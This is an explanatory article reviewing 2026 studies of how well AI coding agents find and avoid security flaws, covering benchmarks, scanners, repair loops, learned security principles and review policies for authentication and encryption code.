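| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 2.4 | $3.33 |

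The differences among the top four are not statistically significant, and each model reviewed each change only once. Together, the eight models found 242 flaws and missed 23. Some models' training data may have included the fixes, but flaws fixed after the training cutoff were not clearly harder to find for the five models that the researchers could test.

In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation. For example, a nine-line change to curl left the program with a pointer to memory that it would later free. All eight agents reported something in that file, but four described a memory leak, which is much less dangerous. The strict scoring may understate how useful such a report is, because a careful developer who investigates the wrong explanation might still notice the real flaw, though they might also fix only the imaginary problem.

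There is no separate result for authentication or cryptography. OpenSSL supplied 29 of the cases, but a flaw in an encryption library can be an ordinary memory error, such as a buffer overflow caused by an overlong initialization vector. The results for logic errors are probably a better guide to login code. On average, the agents found 51.5% of logic errors and 73.1% of memory-safety flaws. They also found 69.6% of the flaws whose explanation involved one file, but only 38.5% of those whose explanation involved five or more. The vault's session fix poses the same difficulty on a small scale, because the flaw at logout is in a function that the agent didn't edit.

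### How many false alarms

Yang and colleagues also gave the agents each change with its later fix included. The judge never credited an agent with finding the old flaw there, which could look like a perfect record on false alarms. But the judge gives credit only when two conditions hold:

```
credit = the report describes the flaw  AND  the flaw is in the code
```

The second condition is false in repaired code, so an agent that wrongly reported the old flaw would get the same verdict as one that reported nothing. Yang and colleagues state that their results don't measure false alarms.

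The agents still reported problems after the repair. Opus 5.5 reported at least one in 85.3% of the repaired changes, and GPT-5.6 sol did so in 59.6%. Some of these findings may be real, because nobody checked the repaired changes for other flaws. At the same number of findings per change, a team that had Opus 5.5 review 100 changes could expect roughly 220 findings. If one change contained a serious flaw, the agent would probably find it, but someone would have to pick that finding out from the rest.

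Specialised review software doesn't remove this trade-off. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 sol's detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing, and raised the cost about fivefold. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's detection rate by 7.7 points on the 260 changes it completed, but it also raised the average number of findings per vulnerable change from 2.5 to 8.4 and the median cost about tenfold.

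### Who mentions vulnerabilities in pull requests

Automatic updaters mention known vulnerabilities far more often than people or coding agents do. In *Who Said CVE?*, Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (2026) searched pull requests from January to July 2025 for identifiers such as CVE and CWE numbers. They used the popular repositories in AIDev, the collection of agents' pull requests that Rabbi and Siddiq also studied. They also added other pull requests from the same projects if those pull requests contained an identifier.

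| Who wrote the mention | Mentions | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 5,345 | 4,184 |
| People | 2,302 | 1,247 |
| Coding agents | 90 | 34 |

Two bots that update outside packages, Dependabot and Renovate, account for most of the bots' mentions. Of the 70 pull requests the researchers read, 47 were dependency updates and only 12 fixed or mitigated a vulnerability in some other way. The counts therefore mostly show who passes on news of published flaws. They reveal little about who notices new flaws, because a newly introduced flaw, such as a missing login check, has no CVE number. They also can't show how often each group raises security, since the added pull requests all contained an identifier.

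The same researchers plan to fill this gap. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026) is a registered report, a study design published before there are results. They will collect all pull requests from the same projects and period, then search for phrases such as "unauthorized access" as well as formal identifiers. They will also run the scanner Semgrep before and after each change to see whether a warning corresponds to a real flaw, and examine how reviewers respond. This comparison could be unreliable for login code, because if a reviewer correctly points out a missing permission check and Semgrep has no rule for it, they will count no vulnerability.

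### Developers' confidence in assisted code

People reviewing an agent's work may also trust it too much. The best-known evidence is an early experiment by Perry and colleagues, who gave programming tasks in Python, JavaScript and C to people with and without an AI assistant. According to *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that habits such as giving more context and rephrasing requests helped. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) notes that participants with security experience were less likely to trust and copy the assistant's output. The experiment predates today's agents, so it is better evidence about people than about current tools.

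In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write more working code but gave limited help with security. Few participants raised security with Copilot, even though the researchers had told them they would evaluate it, and many didn't realise that their final code was insecure. This supports the part of Perry and colleagues' finding about misplaced confidence, but it doesn't confirm that an assistant makes code less secure than the same person would write alone.

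### Why scanners find a written-down key more easily than a missing check

A static analysis tool doesn't suffer from overconfidence, but it needs a rule for what to look for. A key written into the source code has a recognisable form:

```
rule:   a name containing KEY or SECRET, then "=", then a quoted string
match:  JWT_SECRET = "supersecretkey"
```

The rule requires no knowledge of the application, so it will work in almost any project, though it will cause some false alarms, for instance on fake keys in test files.

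A missing login check leaves nothing to match. Consider two lines from a shop:

```js
app.get("/products/:id", showProduct);     // anyone may look
app.get("/invoices/:id", showInvoice);     // only the customer may look
```

Both lines have the same form, but only the second is a mistake. To distinguish them, the tool would need a way to identify invoices as private. A developer can provide this with a rule that requires a login on every address except those on a short public list. The rule could still miss connections outside the ordinary list of addresses, such as the racing games' WebSockets.

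A secret sent to the wrong place is difficult for a different reason:

```js
localStorage.setItem("theme", value);      // harmless
localStorage.setItem("vaultKey", value);   // exposes the vault
```

More advanced tools follow a value from where it enters the program to where it ends up. Someone still has to tell the tool which values are secret and which destinations are forbidden. The session fix converts the secret from a key object to raw bytes and then to Base64 text, so the tool also has to follow it through both conversions. For the leak check, the tool would have to accept a request containing five characters of a hash and reject one containing all forty. The planted-marker test avoids some of this work because it examines a running program.

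### Repairing code as soon as it is written

A team can also run scanners while the model is still working and ask it to fix the problems they find. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) tested this with four Claude models and 26 Python programming requests covering nine types of weakness, including hardcoded credentials. A second instance of the same model reviewed each program. The first instance then rewrote the code using the review, examples of real vulnerabilities and advice for that type of weakness. In one version, it also received findings from two static analysis tools, CodeQL and Bandit. Surikov ran each version ten times per model.

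| Model | Findings per program at first | After repair with review only | After repair with review and scanner findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Findings fell by 42% on average with the review alone and by 57% when the model also saw output from the scanners, CodeQL and Bandit. The 42% figure is better evidence because those scanners also scored the final code, so the model in the second version had already seen some of what it would be scored on. Neither version included a comparison in which the model tried again without a review.

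Depending on the model and version, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of finding, so a pipeline has to scan again after every repair, as this one did. But Surikov didn't test whether the repaired programs still worked, and a program can easily have fewer findings because it has lost a feature. He also acknowledges that the two scanners miss authentication flaws and logic errors, so the reduction may be real even if the vault's key is still in `localStorage`.

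### Rules that come from an agent's own failures

Repairing a vulnerability doesn't teach an agent to avoid it next time. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running the same open model, Qwen3.6. When shown the security tests their code had failed, the agents fixed the flaw 85.7% of the time. In a new session, they wrote the same type of vulnerability in 26.7% of attempts at a later task, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. None of the agents had saved the lesson in its instruction file or memory without being told to.

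Published security principles didn't help much either. Guo and colleagues added guidance of increasing detail to the prompt and counted how often the agent wrote working code with the vulnerability:

| Guidance | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line reminder about security | 25.3% |
| All 218 OWASP secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
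| Relevant principle, restated for this kind of code | 16.7% |
| Instructions written for this particular task | 6.9% |

The first three kinds of guidance had no statistically clear effect, even though an OWASP principle directly addressed the vulnerability in 19 of the 27 later tasks. But the principles are very general. In one task, the agent had to stop users from filling a shared cache, and the relevant advice included "Validate data length." The restated version told it to limit the number of entries and the size of each one, and to keep accepting data within those limits. An agent can act on that without working out what the principle means for a cache. The NIST text in Singh and colleagues' login experiment may have helped for the same reason, because it described the kind of system the agents were building.

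PRECEPT automates this restatement. It starts with a library of published principles, which the agent can open while it works, and repeats four steps:

1. The agent attempts 507 training tasks. The system records which principles it opened, what it wrote and which tests failed.
2. Other instances of the same model look for the cause. There may have been no suitable principle, or the agent may not have opened it, may have applied it badly or may have applied it so strictly that the program rejects valid input.
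3. They redraft the principle to state where it applies, what the code must check and what it must still allow. They may not include names or details from a training task.
4. The agent runs again with the old and new versions. The system keeps the revision only if the statistics favour it and the amount of working code hasn't clearly fallen more than three percentage points below the level without a library.

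One principle concerned redirects, which a site may use after login to return a customer to the page she wanted. With an early revision, the agent's code checked the destination but accepted `//evil.com`, which a browser treats as the address of another website. That failure was a signal for the system to change the check rather than write a new principle.

The final libraries helped on 129 tasks from groups that the training had not included:

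| Agent | Working code, before → after | Working and secure, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 51.3% → 51.4% | 41.7% → 50.6% |
| Claude Code | 46.3% → 49.8% | 36.9% → 48.5% |
| Qwen Code | 45.0% → 48.9% | 36.9% → 47.8% |

Of the working code, 97.1% to 98.5% was secure, as Guo and colleagues emphasise, but only about half of the attempts produced working code. In the earlier experiment, the libraries also reduced repeated vulnerabilities from 26.7% to 11.5%.

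Codex's results were mixed on the types of weakness closest to login and encryption code. On three tasks about broken cryptography, the share of its code that was both working and secure rose from 0% to 63.3% with the library. On ten tasks about cross-site request forgery, that share rose from 42% to 56%, but all the working code was already secure without the library, so the improvement came from writing more code that worked. On ten tasks about incorrect authorization, Codex never produced working code with or without the library.

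### Where the learned rules cost working code

Results got worse on some tasks, which the average does not show. On command-injection tasks, the share of Codex's code that worked fell from 69% to 46%. Codex was following a principle it had learned from a different weakness, which was to fill in templates with a particular Python function. That function treats double curly brackets differently from the templates in these tasks, so the output was harmless but wrong.

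The rules also transferred badly to JavaScript. When Qwen Code used its Python library on nine JavaScript tasks, the share of working code that was secure rose from 60.3% to 77.8%, but the share of code that worked fell from 86.7% to 60.0%. Multiplying these figures gives a fall from about 52% to 47% in the share of all code that was both working and secure.

In real repositories, the libraries made no clear difference. Guo and colleagues used tasks from SusVibes, the benchmark with the Django login example. Codex wrote code that worked and was secure in 6.9% of attempts without guidance, and in the same share with a library learned from other SusVibes projects. Avoiding about half of the failures they examined required knowing how the specific project enforces security. The agents also made a median of 108 tool calls per task, compared with 9 on the small tasks, and rarely returned to the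 principles after they began editing. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it casts doubt on whether a general library would have protected the vault, where the agent needed to know why one key was non-extractable.

Each library took 35,600 to 46,400 agent runs to develop. Using it roughly doubled the amount of text the agent read per task.

### What to let an agent do alone

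Teams can also limit what an agent may do with authentication and encryption code. None of the studies described so far tests these limits directly, so the case for each depends on related evidence.

A rule that lets the agent propose changes but not merge them gives someone a chance to stop a bad change, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reviews it. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 58.2% of agents' pull requests in popular repositories received no explicit review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look, according to the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). The rule is easy to set up, but every change then has to wait for a person, and the wait adds no protection if that person approves without reading.

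**Write down the security properties before the edit.** For the vault, the list might be:

```
1. JavaScript can never read the bytes of the vault key.
2. After logout, no usable copy of the key remains on the device.
3. No request to another company contains a password or its full hash.
```

The session fix breaks the first two properties and the leak check breaks the third, so a reviewer could reject both without working out again why those properties matter. The best related evidence is the drop from 27.5% to 6.9% when Guo and colleagues gave agents instructions for the particular task. That is probably close to the best case, because whoever wrote those instructions already knew the vulnerability. In SusVibes, naming only the type of weakness helped much less. An expert has to spend time on the list before every sensitive edit, although a project can reuse its list and turn some entries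 into tests or machine-checked contracts. Even a sensible list can miss an attack. Passbolt's lookups while the user typed, for example, would have satisfied all three properties.

Using established libraries can help. Ong and Vikati's agents did better with a framework that supplied some protections automatically. But more than a third of the programs in Lu and colleagues' experiment misused an established cryptography library, and the packages that Andročec's agents added had known vulnerabilities. A good library can make a home-made token check or cipher unnecessary, but someone still has to decide where the application should keep the key. Libraries also need updates, though bots already handle many of those.

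**A team can require a named expert to approve changes to certain files.** Perry and colleagues found that people with security experience trusted AI output less, which gives some reason to expect better reviews from them. The main difficulty is choosing the files. If the list covered `session.js` and `crypto.js`, the expert would review the vault's session fix, but the agent could put the leak check in a new file that nobody had listed. One of Yang and colleagues' cases shows how a flaw can span listed and unlisted files. A change to Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, made a function expect a different kind of number, while unchanged code elsewhere kept sending the old kind.

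By a rough calculation, this last rule would take less of people's time than automatic review of every change. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week, about 4% of them concern security, as in Siddiq and colleagues' survey, and an expert needs an hour for each of those. Expert approval then takes four hours a week but doesn't cover the other 96 changes. Reviewing all 100 with Opus 5.5 would cost about $44 in model fees, and a person would need 18 hours to check the resulting 220 findings at five minutes each. Reading only the first finding in each report would reduce this to about seven hours, but in Yang and colleagues' test, Opus 5.5's first finding identified the flaw in only 47% to 55% of the vulnerable changes, compared with 74% for its full reports.
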